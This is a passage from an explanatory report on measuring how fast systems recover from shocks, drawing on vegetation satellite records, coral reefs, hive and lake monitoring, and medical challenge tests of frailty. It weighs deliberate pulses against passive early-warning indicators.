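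Real landscapes also vary from place to place. Van de Leemput and colleagues simulated this by letting the growth rate differ by up to 20% from its average. They cleared places at random, 100 times for each level of grazing. The average recovery rate still fell clearly as the landscape approached collapse, but individual results varied widely. Correcting for the size of each clearing, or for the number of neighbours each patch had, reduced the spread. A field researcher would need many clearings and some knowledge of how the landscape is connected to do the same.

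The model leaves out much of what happens in a real clearing. Some plants regrow from parts that survive underground, so their regrowth hardly depends on the surroundings. In seagrass meadows, open spaces attract swans, which can delay or prevent regrowth. Clearing there changes local conditions as well as removing plants, so the regrowth time partly reflects the effect of the swans.

Despite these problems, a local shock has practical advantages. A researcher could clear and monitor a small area of underwater plants in a shallow lake instead of removing 10% of the plants from the entire lake. The signal may also stand out better from natural fluctuations, because going from full cover to none is a large change. A small clearing also puts less of the system at risk, although it can still start a collapse that spreads. The approach fails for anything that mixes quickly, such as algae in open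 water, because mixing fills a local gap before the algae can regrow. In such cases, van de Leemput and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole population.

They also point out that a slow recovery can be good news. If an invasive plant has taken over a landscape, the places where it regrows most slowly after clearing may be the most promising for restoring the original vegetation. In a well-connected landscape, the cleared area may have to be large before the original plants can hold it. Trial clearings of different sizes could indicate how large.

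## Recovery after droughts, storms and other natural shocks

Droughts, fires and storms damage forests and reefs every year, and researchers can use this damage in place of a deliberate shock. A researcher can search a long record of the state variable for sudden drops, fit an exponential curve to the recovery after each one, and compare the recovery rates across places or decades. An operator of software agents could do the same with past outages. The fitted curve is the same as in a pulse test, but the researcher doesn't choose the size, place or timing of the shock, and often has no evidence of it outside the record.

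### Vegetation seen from space

In 2022, Taylor Smith, Dominik Traxl and Niklas Boers used this method on vegetation worldwide to see whether recovery rates after large drops match those from passive monitoring of the same places. Their study is probably the largest direct comparison of the two methods.

Their main record was vegetation optical depth, a satellite microwave measurement that depends mostly on how dense the leaves and wood are. It covers 1992 to 2017 in grid cells about 25 kilometres wide. A second record, from 1981 to 2015, measured greenness. They left out cells with farmland or towns, converted both records to two readings a month, and subtracted the seasonal cycle and the long-term trend.

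They looked for drops by moving a nine-month window along each series and comparing the average of its first half with that of its second. They counted the steepest 1% of changes in each cell as possible shocks. Every cell has a steepest 1%, even if nothing happened there, so they also required the original reading to fall by more than 0.01. They then compared the five years before each drop with the five years after it, and kept the drop only if the vegetation had returned to its earlier state. For the drops they kept, they fitted an exponential to the five years after the lowest point.

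The readings for one cell in the Brazilian Amazon show large drops in 2007 and 2010. Curves fitted to the two recoveries gave rates of 0.34 and 0.41 per time step and explained 32% and 44% of the variation. These are loose fits, but the global map required only 20%. The map contains 11,538 recoveries in 10,620 cells, barely more than one per cell on average. Event-based rates can therefore be used to compare places, but they can hardly show whether recovery in any one place is slowing down.

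The theory behind passive monitoring predicts that the autocorrelation from one time step to the next is e^(−λ) and that the variance is proportional to 1/λ, if the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. Smith, Traxl and Boers calculated both from the five years before each drop and compared them with the λ fitted to the recovery afterwards. Both relationships had roughly the predicted shape. The match improved when they kept only the better exponential fits, so part of the disagreement came from errors in the fitted values of λ.

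The absolute values agreed less well. On the maps, the scale runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 per time step for the fitted rates, but reaches 3 for the rates from autocorrelation and stops at about 0.6 for those from variance. Autocorrelation thus mostly made recovery look too fast, and variance made it look too slow. The three researchers write recovery rates as negative numbers, so they call the first error an underestimate. They advise converting autocorrelation and variance into recovery rates with the relationships they found in the data, not with the theoretical formulas.

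Greenness gave 256,807 recoveries, 22 times as many as optical depth, but a much weaker match because it is a worse state variable. A burnt forest can soon turn green again because grass has replaced the trees, while its optical depth stays low until leaves and stems grow back.

Large shocks were too rare to follow over time, so Smith, Traxl and Boers used autocorrelation and variance to look for trends. Among cells with a significant trend, the share losing resilience rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017. Their comparison only partly supports using the indicators to track change over time, because it is mostly between different places. Two indicators can both show that a rainforest recovers at a different speed from a dry grassland without being sensitive enough to detect a gradual slowing within either.

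### Dry forests as a stand-in for drying forests

A forest may take longer to approach a threshold than satellites have existed. Verbesselt, Umlauf and colleagues (2016), in *Remotely Sensed Slowing Down Indicates Tropical Forest Fragility*, therefore compared tropical forests with different amounts of rain. Across these forests, temporal autocorrelation rose steeply as mean annual rainfall fell to the levels that earlier work had identified as critical. They see this as independent support for a tipping point under drying conditions.

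The study described in Wageningen University's news item *Detecting forest fragility with satellites* (2016) used natural fluctuations in greenness caused by the weather, rather than timing recoveries from individual droughts. As in the salt marshes, comparing places instead of dates works only if the places are otherwise alike.

*Water memory effects and their impacts on global vegetation productivity and resilience* also found slower recovery where there is less rain, but noted that differences in tree cover and canopy height could be the cause. Recovery rates can vary widely even over short distances. *Recruitment Drives Spatial Variation in Recovery Rates of Resilient Coral Reefs* found that yearly recovery at six sites around Moorea, in French Polynesia, ranged from about 1% to 12% after starfish and then a cyclone had killed about 90% of the island's coral.

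Field measurements give the forest result some support. *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* (2026) compares satellite autocorrelation with the trees' hydraulic safety margin, a measure of how well they cope with drier conditions. Forests with a larger margin recovered faster, and the margin explained up to 57% of the differences. But the relationship depended on the vegetation index, how often the satellite took readings and the length of the time window.

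Satellites also perform worst over dense tropical forest. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) recounts that the two passive estimates of λ agree less there than elsewhere. In *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026) could neither confirm nor refute earlier claims that the Amazon is losing resilience. They used an optical greenness index, which hardly changes once a canopy is dense, and clouds often interrupt its measurements.

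### Slower recovery on the Great Barrier Reef

Researchers have monitored the Great Barrier Reef for long enough to see coral recovery slow. Using long-term monitoring data from more than 90 reefs, Ortiz, Wolff and colleagues (2018) found in *Impaired recovery of the Great Barrier Reef under cumulative stress* that coral recovery rates fell by an average of 84% between 1992 and 2010. The University of Queensland (2018) said the decline was consistent across all the coral types studied. By 2010, some important types hardly recovered at all, although some reefs still recovered quickly.

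If recovery is exponential, an 84% fall in its rate makes it take about six times as long, so a reef that once needed eight years would need fifty. Later events make it unlikely that the reefs were close to a tipping point, although the square-root law for a fold would imply that less than 3% of the original distance was left. Ortiz and colleagues mention fast recovery on some central and southern reefs after 2010, and their model suggests that recovery rates respond quickly when stress eases. In *Emergent patterns of reef fish diversity correlate with coral assemblage shifts*, average coral cover fell from 40.0% in 1995–2000 to 31.5% in 2011–2015, then rose to 36.0% in 2016–2022.

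Ortiz and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown in recovery to water quality, warming and the lingering effects of cyclones, starfish outbreaks and bleaching. These pressures can slow growth directly, as flooding can in a salt marsh. The study is therefore strong evidence that the reefs had become worse at recovering, but it does not locate a tipping point.

Reef recoveries also start from much larger losses than a pulse test would cause. In the simplest growth model, the logistic curve, this makes no difference, because sparse coral multiplies at the same rate as a small gap closes near full cover. In a system with a fold, the two rates can be unrelated. In the grazing model, for example, very sparse vegetation grows at a rate of 1 however heavy the grazing, while λ at the stable state falls to zero as the system nears the fold. A researcher who measured only regrowth from very low biomass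 could miss the approaching collapse.

### Shocks of unknown size and length

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods based on slowing down need small disturbances. A fire or a severe drought is often too large. When it is, comparing places that suffered different losses confuses resilience with bad luck.

One remedy is to measure the damage separately. *Fire severity and recovery across Europe* (2025) takes the date and location of each fire from a European database of burnt areas. It defines severity as the percentage of leaf area lost, so that an analyst can compare fires of similar severity. It counts recovery as complete when the one-year average of leaf area comes within one standard deviation of its level before the fire. This cut-off is looser for sites that fluctuate more. Slowly recovering sites tend to fluctuate more,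 so they will reach the cut-off too early compared with the others.

Recovery rate also depends on the kind of shock. Reefs recover more slowly after cyclones than after starfish outbreaks, possibly because cyclones also break up the reef's structure, according to *The Importance of Coral Larval Recruitment for the Recovery of Reefs*. If cyclones became more common from one decade to the next, average recovery would slow even if no reef had become less resilient. *Disturbance and the Dynamics of Coral Cover on the Great Barrier Reef* allows for this by fitting logistic growth to the five years after each disturbance, with a separate growth rate for each type of disturbance.

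A natural shock may also keep harming a system long after it seems to be over. *Decadal erosion of coral assemblages by multiple disturbances in the Palm Islands* reports that a cyclone in 2011 cut coral cover on two islands' reefs to 4.1%. Cover kept falling to 1.6% in 2014, then rose to 27.0% by 2017. The recovery rate is 3.8 percentage points a year if measured from the cyclone and 8.5 if measured from the low point. Smith, Traxl and Boers started their fits at the low point but searched for it only within two months of the detected drop, which would be far too short for these reefs.

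Starting the fit later does not help if growth itself begins slowly. Almost half of reefs recovering from 10% cover or less grew slowly for about four years before speeding up (*Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery*, 2024). A single growth curve fitted to the first five years would mostly describe the slow phase. Researchers have therefore begun to fit two phases, or to let the data determine the shape of the curve. *Post-Fire Forest Pulse Recovery* (January 2026) uses the second approach for burnt forests. *Unraveling Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity and Driving Mechanism of Vegetation Recovery* (July 2026) describes similarly irregular regrowth on slopes that slid during the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China. Flexible curves fit better, but they do not give a single λ to compare between sites.

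When the normal level itself moves during the recovery, it is possible to estimate that movement and λ together. The 2026 method of Smith and colleagues uses the equation

$$\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} = -\lambda x + m(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here m(t) describes the effect of a moving equilibrium and can include a seasonal cycle and a trend. The more common approach, which the 2022 study also took, is to subtract the seasonal cycle first and then estimate λ from the remainder. In simulations where the true λ was known, several standard ways of subtracting the cycle distorted the estimate substantially, while estimating λ jointly with m(t) gave values close to the true one. The joint method still assumes that λ is constant within each time window, so it cannot correct for slower recovery during a drought.

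### Repeated shocks and different species

Natural shocks often arrive before recovery from the last one is complete. According to *Evaluating multiple causes of persistent low microwave backscatter from Amazon forests*, earlier researchers concluded that the Amazon canopy needed more than four years to recover from the 2005 drought, which could have left it more vulnerable to the 2010 drought. Projections in *Identification of two-phase recovery for interpretation of coral reef monitoring data* suggest that reefs with a slow first phase of recovery will probably never reach 15% cover if major disturbances come less than five years apart.

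Sorting sites by their history helps separate these effects. *Spatiotemporal dynamic of subtropical forest carbon storage and its resistance and resilience* groups Chinese forests by whether they had one, two or three consecutive drought years up to 2011, and compares how the groups recovered. This method requires many sites because it splits them into smaller groups.

Vegetation or coral can also return to its former abundance with a different mix of species. *Recovery of coral assemblages despite acute and recurrent disturbances* reports that four years after one of the most extreme coral declines on record, Moorea had as many colonies as before, but the mix of species had changed. Central European forests are regrowing well after recent disturbances, but *Tree Regeneration After Unprecedented Forest Disturbances in Central Europe* (February 2026) concludes that the young trees are poorly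 suited to the future climate. Detecting such changes requires recording species as well as cover, but satellites identify species poorly and field surveys are done in only a few places.

### Sites that never recover

An exponential recovery can be fitted only where a site recovers, so Smith, Traxl and Boers kept only places that returned to their earlier state. They acknowledge that they probably missed many important transitions. *Global vegetation resilience linked to water availability and variability* uses the same filter, mainly to remove false detections. The filter suits a comparison of two ways to estimate λ, but the remaining sites are a poor guide to the resilience of a whole region.

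The grazing model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a drought removes 40% of the vegetation everywhere. Sites with a grazing rate of c = 2.0 can recover from losses of up to 73%, those at c = 2.3 from up to 56%, and those at c = 2.5 from only up to 37%. Region A has ten sites at c = 2.3. Region B has four at c = 2.0 and six at c = 2.5. Suppose also that the late part of each return gives the site's true recovery rate.

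| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Average λ of all ten sites before the drought | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sites that return after the drought | 10 | 4 |
| Average λ of the sites that return | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Region B has lost six of its ten sites, yet its fitted recovery rate is over 40% higher than region A's. The drought removed exactly the sites that recovered most slowly, because sites near a fold have both low recovery rates and small basins. Similarly, if someone had measured region B with small pulses before the drought and measured the surviving sites afterwards, its average recovery rate would seem to have risen from 0.30 to 0.47.

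The simplest correction is to report how many sites recovered as well as how fast. *Disturbance and the Dynamics of Coral Cover on the Great Barrier Reef* counts a reef as declined if it lost a third of its coral, and as recovered once it is back to at least half its earlier cover. But it excludes reefs that started with little coral and never reached the regional average of 29%, some of which may have been in the worst condition.

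Another option is to assign a recovery rate of zero to every site that did not recover. Region B's average would be 0.19, which is lower than its true average before the drought but at least ranks it below region A. Methods from medical survival studies avoid inventing a rate by recording only that the site had not recovered when observations ended. Such a site may have tipped or may just be recovering slowly, and five years of data may not be enough to tell which.

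## Deliberate shocks compared with passive monitoring

Droughts and storms large enough to produce a measurable recovery are rare, so passive monitoring estimates the recovery rate only from the small random disturbances that occur constantly. A precise estimate takes a long time to obtain, and it is correct only if the disturbances behave as the method assumes.

### Recovery rates from natural fluctuations

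Let x be the deviation from the stable state. The usual model adds random disturbances to the exponential return:

$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The first term pulls the system back at the recovery rate λ. The second is white noise of strength σ, meaning disturbances that are unrelated from one moment to the next.

After a time Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of any deviation is left, and the disturbances that have arrived since then have nothing to do with it. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is therefore

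$$\text{AC1} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{AC1})}{\Delta t}$$

The variance V comes from a balance. The return to equilibrium removes variance at a rate of 2λV, while the noise adds it at a rate of σ². The two are equal when

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

In the tank of algae, the recovery rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1 per day when the flow sped up. If the strength of the noise stayed constant, this drop would raise the autocorrelation between daily readings from 0.61 to 0.90 and increase the variance fivefold.

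In 1995, the ecologist Anthony Ives connected resilience with population variability. In 2004, Hermann Held and Thomas Kleinen used autocorrelation to look for an approaching collapse of the Atlantic circulation in a climate model. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) illustrated such indicators with simulated ecological data in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*.

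### Noise that looks like slowing

Variance depends on both λ and σ. If rougher weather over the tank increased σ² fivefold, the variance would also increase fivefold, even though the algae recovered as fast as before.

Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, but it does depend on how long each disturbance lasts. Suppose the disturbances are spells of weather that fade at a rate κ, instead of white noise. The correlation between readings a time t apart is then

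$$\rho(t) = \frac{\kappa e^{-\lambda t} - \lambda e^{-\kappa t}}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

Swapping κ and λ leaves this formula unchanged. A tank that recovers at 0.5 per day under weather that fades at 0.1 has exactly the same autocorrelation, at every lag, as a tank that recovers at 0.1 under weather that fades at 0.5. No amount of passive data on biomass alone can tell the healthy tank from the stressed one. The daily autocorrelation is 0.98 in both, and the white-noise formula would turn that into a recovery rate of 0.02 per day, which is wrong for either tank. (These figures are this report's own calculations.)

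A deliberate pulse lets the experimenter distinguish the recovery rate λ from the effects of the noise. If the experimenter removes d grams of algae at a time unrelated to the weather, the average deficit after time t is d·e^(−λt), whatever σ and κ are. The noise only scatters the readings around that curve. A pulse ten times the standard deviation of the natural fluctuations still leaves a deficit larger than that standard deviation after two relaxation times, so the fit hardly depends on the kind of noise. With a pulse of one standard deviation, the experimenter has to average many recoveries to make the fit equally insensitive to the noise.

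Statisticians can also try to model the noise better. Strong correlated noise degrades the usual indicators, so Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, estimate the slope of the restoring force directly. This helps when the model is roughly right, but because of the symmetry above, some cases need information from outside the record.

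Smith and colleagues note that a change in a sensor's signal-to-noise ratio can also alter both indicators without any loss of stability. Random measurement error lowers the autocorrelation, so replacing a poor sensor with a good one halfway through a record makes the system appear to slow down.

### What a pulse is worth

The following calculation, which is this report's own, compares pulses with waiting. Over a short time dt, x changes by −λx dt plus noise with variance σ²dt. Dividing the change by −x dt gives an estimate of λ whose variance is σ²/(x²dt). The information in that estimate is the inverse of its variance, and information from successive moments adds up:

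$$I = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int x^2\,dt$$

The system therefore reveals most about λ when it is far from equilibrium. Under passive monitoring, x² averages σ²/(2λ), so a record of length T carries

$$I_{\text{passive}} = \frac{T}{2\lambda}$$

A pulse of size d adds a deviation of d·e^(−λt). Writing d as k standard deviations of the natural fluctuations, so that d² = k²σ²/(2λ), the extra information is

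$$I_{\text{pulse}} = \frac{d^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2} = \frac{k^2}{4\lambda^2}$$

Setting the two equal gives T = k²/(2λ). A pulse of k standard deviations is thus worth k²/2 relaxation times of waiting.

The standard error of λ is at best 1/√I, so 10% precision requires I = 100/λ². The table shows how long that takes if the experimenter applies a pulse every three relaxation times and also uses the natural fluctuations. The last column gives the number of independent copies, each pulsed once, that would reach the same precision within three relaxation times.

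| Pulse size, in standard deviations | Waiting that one pulse replaces, in relaxation times | Time to 10% precision with one system, in relaxation times | Copies needed to finish in three relaxation times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulse | – | 200 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 171 | 58 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 80 | 27 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 39 | 13 |
| 10 | 50 | 11 | 4 |

Small pulses shorten the test only slightly. A pulse of one standard deviation is no bigger than the disturbances the system receives anyway, and adding one every three relaxation times shortens the test by 15%. Pulses of three standard deviations make the test 2.5 times as fast. Pulses of ten standard deviations shorten it from 200 relaxation times to 11, so it needs only four pulses.

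Large pulses cannot always be used, because they can cause a collapse. In the grazing model with σ = 0.05, a pulse of ten standard deviations at c = 2.5 covers more than a third of the distance to the ridge. At c = 2.6, the ridge is so close and the fluctuations are so wide that even a pulse of three standard deviations would push the vegetation over it.

Running copies in parallel shortens the measurement without requiring larger shocks. Twenty-seven copies, each shocked once by three standard deviations, give as much information in three relaxation times as a single system gives in 80. Without shocks, 67 copies would give the same information in that time. The MIT yeast experiments also relied on many undisturbed cultures. The copies need independent random disturbances and should start at different points in their fluctuations. Adding copies doesn't remove an error they all share, such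 as a wrong baseline.

A pulse of fixed size helps less as a system slows down. A pulse of size d always replaces a wait of d²/σ² in clock time. If the healthy tank fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 gram, σ² is 1 gram² per day, and a 10-gram pulse replaces 100 days of waiting in either tank. But reaching 10% precision by waiting alone takes 400 days in the healthy tank and 2,000 days in the stressed one. With 10-gram pulses every three relaxation times, it takes about 23 days in the healthy tank and 460 days in the stressed one.

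All these figures assume continuous, error-free readings, a known normal level, white noise and a strictly exponential return. Real tests will take longer. With one reading per relaxation time and the usual autocorrelation estimate, passive monitoring needs about 640 relaxation times instead of 200.

Most field records are far shorter than that. The 28-day windows from Peter Lake covered only about 14 relaxation times if chlorophyll recovered at 0.51 per day. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, similarly argue that a climate record has to be long enough to capture the system's response, but human influence is changing the climate quickly compared with how fast some parts of it respond.

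### Better estimates from untidy records

Recent work has improved estimates of λ from records with seasons, trends and gaps. The regression that Smith and colleagues published in April 2026, described earlier for vegetation, also accepts irregularly spaced readings. Researchers therefore don't have to fill the gaps by interpolation, which itself raises autocorrelation.

Irregular spacing needs a correction of its own. If readings are Δt apart, the regression initially returns a discrete rate that is lower than the true one:

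$$\lambda_{\text{discrete}} = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

If the true recovery rate is 0.5 per day, daily readings give an estimate of 0.39 and readings every four days give 0.22. Recovery can therefore appear to be slowing down just because readings have become less frequent.

This seems to have happened in data from a Greenland ice core. Smith and colleagues looked for slowing before Dansgaard–Oeschger events, rapid shifts in Northern Hemisphere climate during the last ice age. Without the correction, λ appeared to fall before many events, but with it there was no consistent decline. The result for a surging glacier was more encouraging, because λ fell steeply before the ice sped up. However, this was only one glacier, and a glacier's acceleration can distort the estimate if the regression doesn't account for it.

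### Whether a trend makes a forecast

A good estimate of λ can still produce a poor forecast. In an October 2026 review of how to measure forecasting skill, Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a prediction can only be tested if it has a deadline, since "this system will tip at some point" can never be proven false. They also want tests to include systems that don't tip, because otherwise researchers can't learn how often a warning is a false alarm.

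A common score for indicators is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen system that will tip above a randomly chosen one that won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a simple model with a fold at a parameter value of 2. In each of 1,000 simulations, the control parameter rose gradually to either 1 or 3, chosen at random. They took the first 100 runs that tipped and the first 100 that didn't, estimated λ from autocorrelation, and extended the trend in λ² to the end of a fixed time horizon. They counted a low extrapolated value as a warning.

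This worked well when the parameter moved steadily through the fold. Ashwin and colleagues then built cases where it failed because the control parameter turned back before reaching the tipping point, a different part of the system became the slowest to recover, or the system was too far from the fold for the square-root law to hold. Coupled systems were also a problem. If a slow system tips and pushes a fast one towards its own tipping point, the warning for the fast system may appear only after the slow one has started to tip.

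Pulses would not have prevented these failures, because they measure the current λ and the mistake was extrapolating its trend. Du Plessis and colleagues set out four conditions for methods based on slowing down. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation, the noise must be simple and weak, the data must be good enough, and the trend must continue according to the expected law. Pulses help with the noise and the data, but they don't make the other two conditions any more certain.

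*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes a method meant to distinguish real approaches to a tipping point from ordinary trends. As the control parameter changes, the method fits a straight line and a power law to the variance. The power law goes to infinity at some future value of the parameter, and that value is the estimated tipping point. The method raises an alarm when the power law fits much better than the line three times in a row.

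Masuda ran 100 simulations of each of several systems, taking 100 readings at each of up to 50 parameter values. The method detected 93% to 100% of the approaching bifurcations, depending on the system. It raised no false alarms in two systems that had no bifurcation, including the grazing model with a carrying capacity of 2, for which extrapolation from recovery rates had earlier been misleading.

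In one of those two controls, variance rose in a straight line. This trend was more consistent than that of any system approaching a bifurcation, as measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that many studies use as their main evidence. The shape of the rise distinguished the control from those systems.

Locating the tipping point was harder. An estimate counted as correct if it missed the true tipping point by no more than 10% of the parameter range that the simulation covered. In the grazing model with its fold at 2.604, 91% of estimates were correct, but only 21% were correct in a consumer-resource model with a Hopf bifurcation. In another model, noise that persisted over time and irregular parameter steps together reduced the share to 32%.

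These simulations use noise of constant strength. If σ² itself grew faster and faster, the variance would follow the same kind of curve and the method could give a false result. Masuda did not apply the method to real data and notes that experimental evidence for diverging variance near tipping points is still limited.

### Tests on hives, lakes and roads

Honey bees are a practical test case because beekeepers already measure hive temperature and would benefit from a warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses 2018 records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with *Varroa* mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

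| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before the collapses, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. Proverbio and colleagues conclude that the simple mean did slightly better, but the sample is too small to support even that. With five hives in each group, a useless indicator would have an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.19 (this report's calculation), and every value in the table lies within that range.

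Standard models of a colony have a transcritical bifurcation, so counting the bees would give as much warning as timing the colony's recovery from a shock. In their simulated one-year records, neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a lasting significant signal, however frequent the readings. In a 10,000-day record, signals became significant after about 1,600 days, but these mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

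The real fluctuations were also far from white noise, and temperature was a poor state variable because it sometimes stayed level while the colony shrank. An experimenter could avoid the noise problem by briefly cooling a hive and timing how long the bees take to warm it. But this test would still measure how well the bees control temperature, which may not reflect how close the colony is to collapse.

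Decades of lake data have given similarly weak results. O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from nine lakes, divided into 44 series leading up to a transition and 242 without one. Most indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model did poorly. The comparison even favoured the indicators, because the researchers removed trends and seasonal cycles using the methods that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that did change.

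The kind of change may explain much of this. O'Brien and colleagues looked at animal and plant plankton separately in each lake, giving 18 cases. Only four showed the combination of features expected from a fold: a sudden shift over time, a matching shift against environmental conditions, and two distinct states. If most abrupt changes in lakes have other causes, recovery rates after a pulse would not predict them either.

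The same may be true of a road that freezes. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) compared variance, autocorrelation and relaxation time between periods before icing and control periods when no ice formed, and found no consistent slowing.

These failures are stronger evidence against passive monitoring than against critical slowing down itself. The field studies had short records, indirect measurements and often no known tipping point, but most people would want to use passive monitoring under those conditions. No study has run pulses alongside passive indicators in the same hives or lakes, so it is unclear whether active probing would have done better.

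### The case for waiting

Passive monitoring is often the sensible choice. Once someone is recording the state variable, estimating resilience from it adds almost no work or expense. Monitoring also can't harm the system, so it doesn't require permission from the people who depend on it.

Two hundred relaxation times is a thousand years for a forest with a relaxation time of five years, but three hours and 20 minutes for a group of software agents with a relaxation time of one minute. An operator may prefer to wait three hours rather than disturb agents that are working for customers.

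Monitoring also runs continuously, so a running estimate can detect a decline that starts the day after a monthly pulse test without waiting for the next test. And natural disturbances may reach parts of a system that the experimenter didn't think to shock.

A long passive record can be used to estimate how long a system will stay in its present basin on average, which small pulses can't provide. Arani, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience*, make this estimate by fitting a model of both the restoring force and the noise to a time series. Unlike λ alone, the estimate accounts for the size of the natural disturbances. The method requires a record in which the system has wandered widely enough to show the shape of the basin.

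### Using both

An operator who can apply pulses can use both methods together. The simplest way is to fit λ to the whole record, including the recovery after each pulse and the ordinary fluctuations between pulses. The times in the pulse table are based on this combined fit.

Pulses can also calibrate the passive indicators. Smith, Traxl and Boers did this for vegetation, using natural shocks instead of deliberate ones. Suppose pulses on the healthy tank give a recovery rate of 0.5 per day, but the daily autocorrelation is 0.8 instead of the expected 0.61. The difference shows that the disturbances persist, so the experimenter can use 0.8 as the baseline for judging later changes in autocorrelation. She should repeat the calibration periodically in case the disturbances have changed.

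When an indicator rises, a pulse can show why. If the variance doubles but pulses still give a recovery rate of 0.5, the disturbances have become stronger and the algae are as stable as before. If the recovery rate has halved, the algae have become less stable.

This suggests using passive monitoring to decide when to test. Suppose five systems out of 100 are heading for collapse, and a passive indicator raises an alarm for 80% of those and 20% of the stable ones. It will flag four of the five, along with 19 stable systems. Only 17% of the alarms are real, which is too few to justify an expensive response. But the operator could apply pulses to those 23 systems instead of all 100, and act on the ones that recover slowly.

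The scheme works only if the passive indicator predicts better than chance. If it doesn't, as seems possible for the hives and most of the lakes, the alarms pick out systems at random and most of the endangered ones go untested. The operator would do better to apply pulses on a fixed schedule until the results show that the indicator beats chance.

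## Challenge tests of frailty in people

Doctors routinely put patients under small physical stresses. A patient stands up while a nurse monitors her blood pressure, or drinks a sugar solution and has her blood tested over the next few hours. Other tests use a hormone injection or a short bout of exercise. Doctors mostly use these tests to diagnose particular diseases, but researchers on ageing want to use them to measure resilience.

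Researchers are especially interested in frailty, a state in which an infection or a fall that others would get over can lead to lasting disability or death. A common definition, the Fried criteria, is based on weight loss, exhaustion, weak grip, slow walking and low activity. Someone with three or more of these is frail, and someone with one or two is prefrail. A frailty index is instead the number of health problems a person has divided by the number on a checklist.

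A frail person's blood pressure and glucose can look normal at rest, because nothing is pushing them away from equilibrium. The review *Multisystem physiological perspective of human frailty and its modulation by physical activity* argues that poor regulation may be undetectable without infection, injury or exertion, and that studies of people at rest have therefore missed much of what frailty is.

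### The idea of a stimulus-response test

*Stimulus-response paradigm for characterizing the loss of resilience in homeostatic regulation associated with frailty* (Varadhan et al., 2008) proposes applying a stimulus, recording the response and fitting a dynamical model to it. If frailty is a loss of resilience in the body's regulation, the fitted parameters should differ between frail and non-frail people. Varadhan and colleagues also hoped to find "sentinel systems", parts of the body whose response would reveal frailty early.

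In *Frailty status and altered glucose-insulin dynamics* (2012), Kalyani and colleagues gave 75 grams of glucose to 73 women aged 84 to 95 who had no known diabetes. They measured glucose and insulin before the drink and four times over the next three hours. Levels two hours after the drink distinguished frail from non-frail women better than fasting levels did, as expected from the argument about resting measurements. But the study compared women at one point in time, so it can't show whether a poor response comes before frailty or results from it.

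A two-hour glucose level also doesn't measure how fast a person recovers. If two women are both 3 units above their fasting glucose after two hours, but one was 4 units above it after one hour and the other was 8, the second is recovering more than three times as fast. *Nonlinear modeling of oral glucose tolerance test response to evaluate associations with aging outcomes* (2024) therefore applies the 2008 framework by fitting a model to the whole curve.

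Most medical challenges aren't clean pulses either, because part of the challenge is still acting while the body recovers.

| Challenge | What is timed | Usual length | What is still acting during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | Blood pressure, heart rate | 2–3 minutes | Gravity, for as long as the person stands |
| Glucose drink | Glucose, insulin | 2–3 hours | Sugar still entering from the gut |
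| Hormone injection | Cortisol | 1 hour | The injected hormone |
| Short exercise | Heart rate | 1–5 minutes | Little, if the person rests |

Standing up is a sustained perturbation, or press, so blood pressure may settle at a different level from when the person was lying down. The glucose drink resembles the nutrient pulse in a lake. If sugar enters the blood at a rate that fades as e^(−μt) and the body clears the excess at a rate λ, swapping μ and λ changes the height of the glucose curve but not its shape. A woman who absorbs sugar slowly and clears it quickly can look much like one who does the opposite, so a model also needs insulin readings or a separate measurement of absorption to tell them apart.

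### Blood pressure after standing

When someone stands up, blood sinks into the legs and blood pressure drops within seconds. The heart speeds up, blood vessels narrow and the leg muscles squeeze blood back towards the heart. People stand up 50 to 60 times a day, so a standing test adds little to what the body already goes through.

The Irish Longitudinal Study on Ageing (TILDA) has tested thousands of people over 50 this way. In *Impaired Orthostatic Blood Pressure Recovery, but not Initial Orthostatic Hypotension, is associated with Unexplained and Injurious Falls*, Finucane, O'Connell and colleagues found that TILDA participants whose blood pressure recovered poorly after standing had more unexplained and injurious falls. A large drop in the first seconds, which in ecological terms is low resistance, showed no such association.

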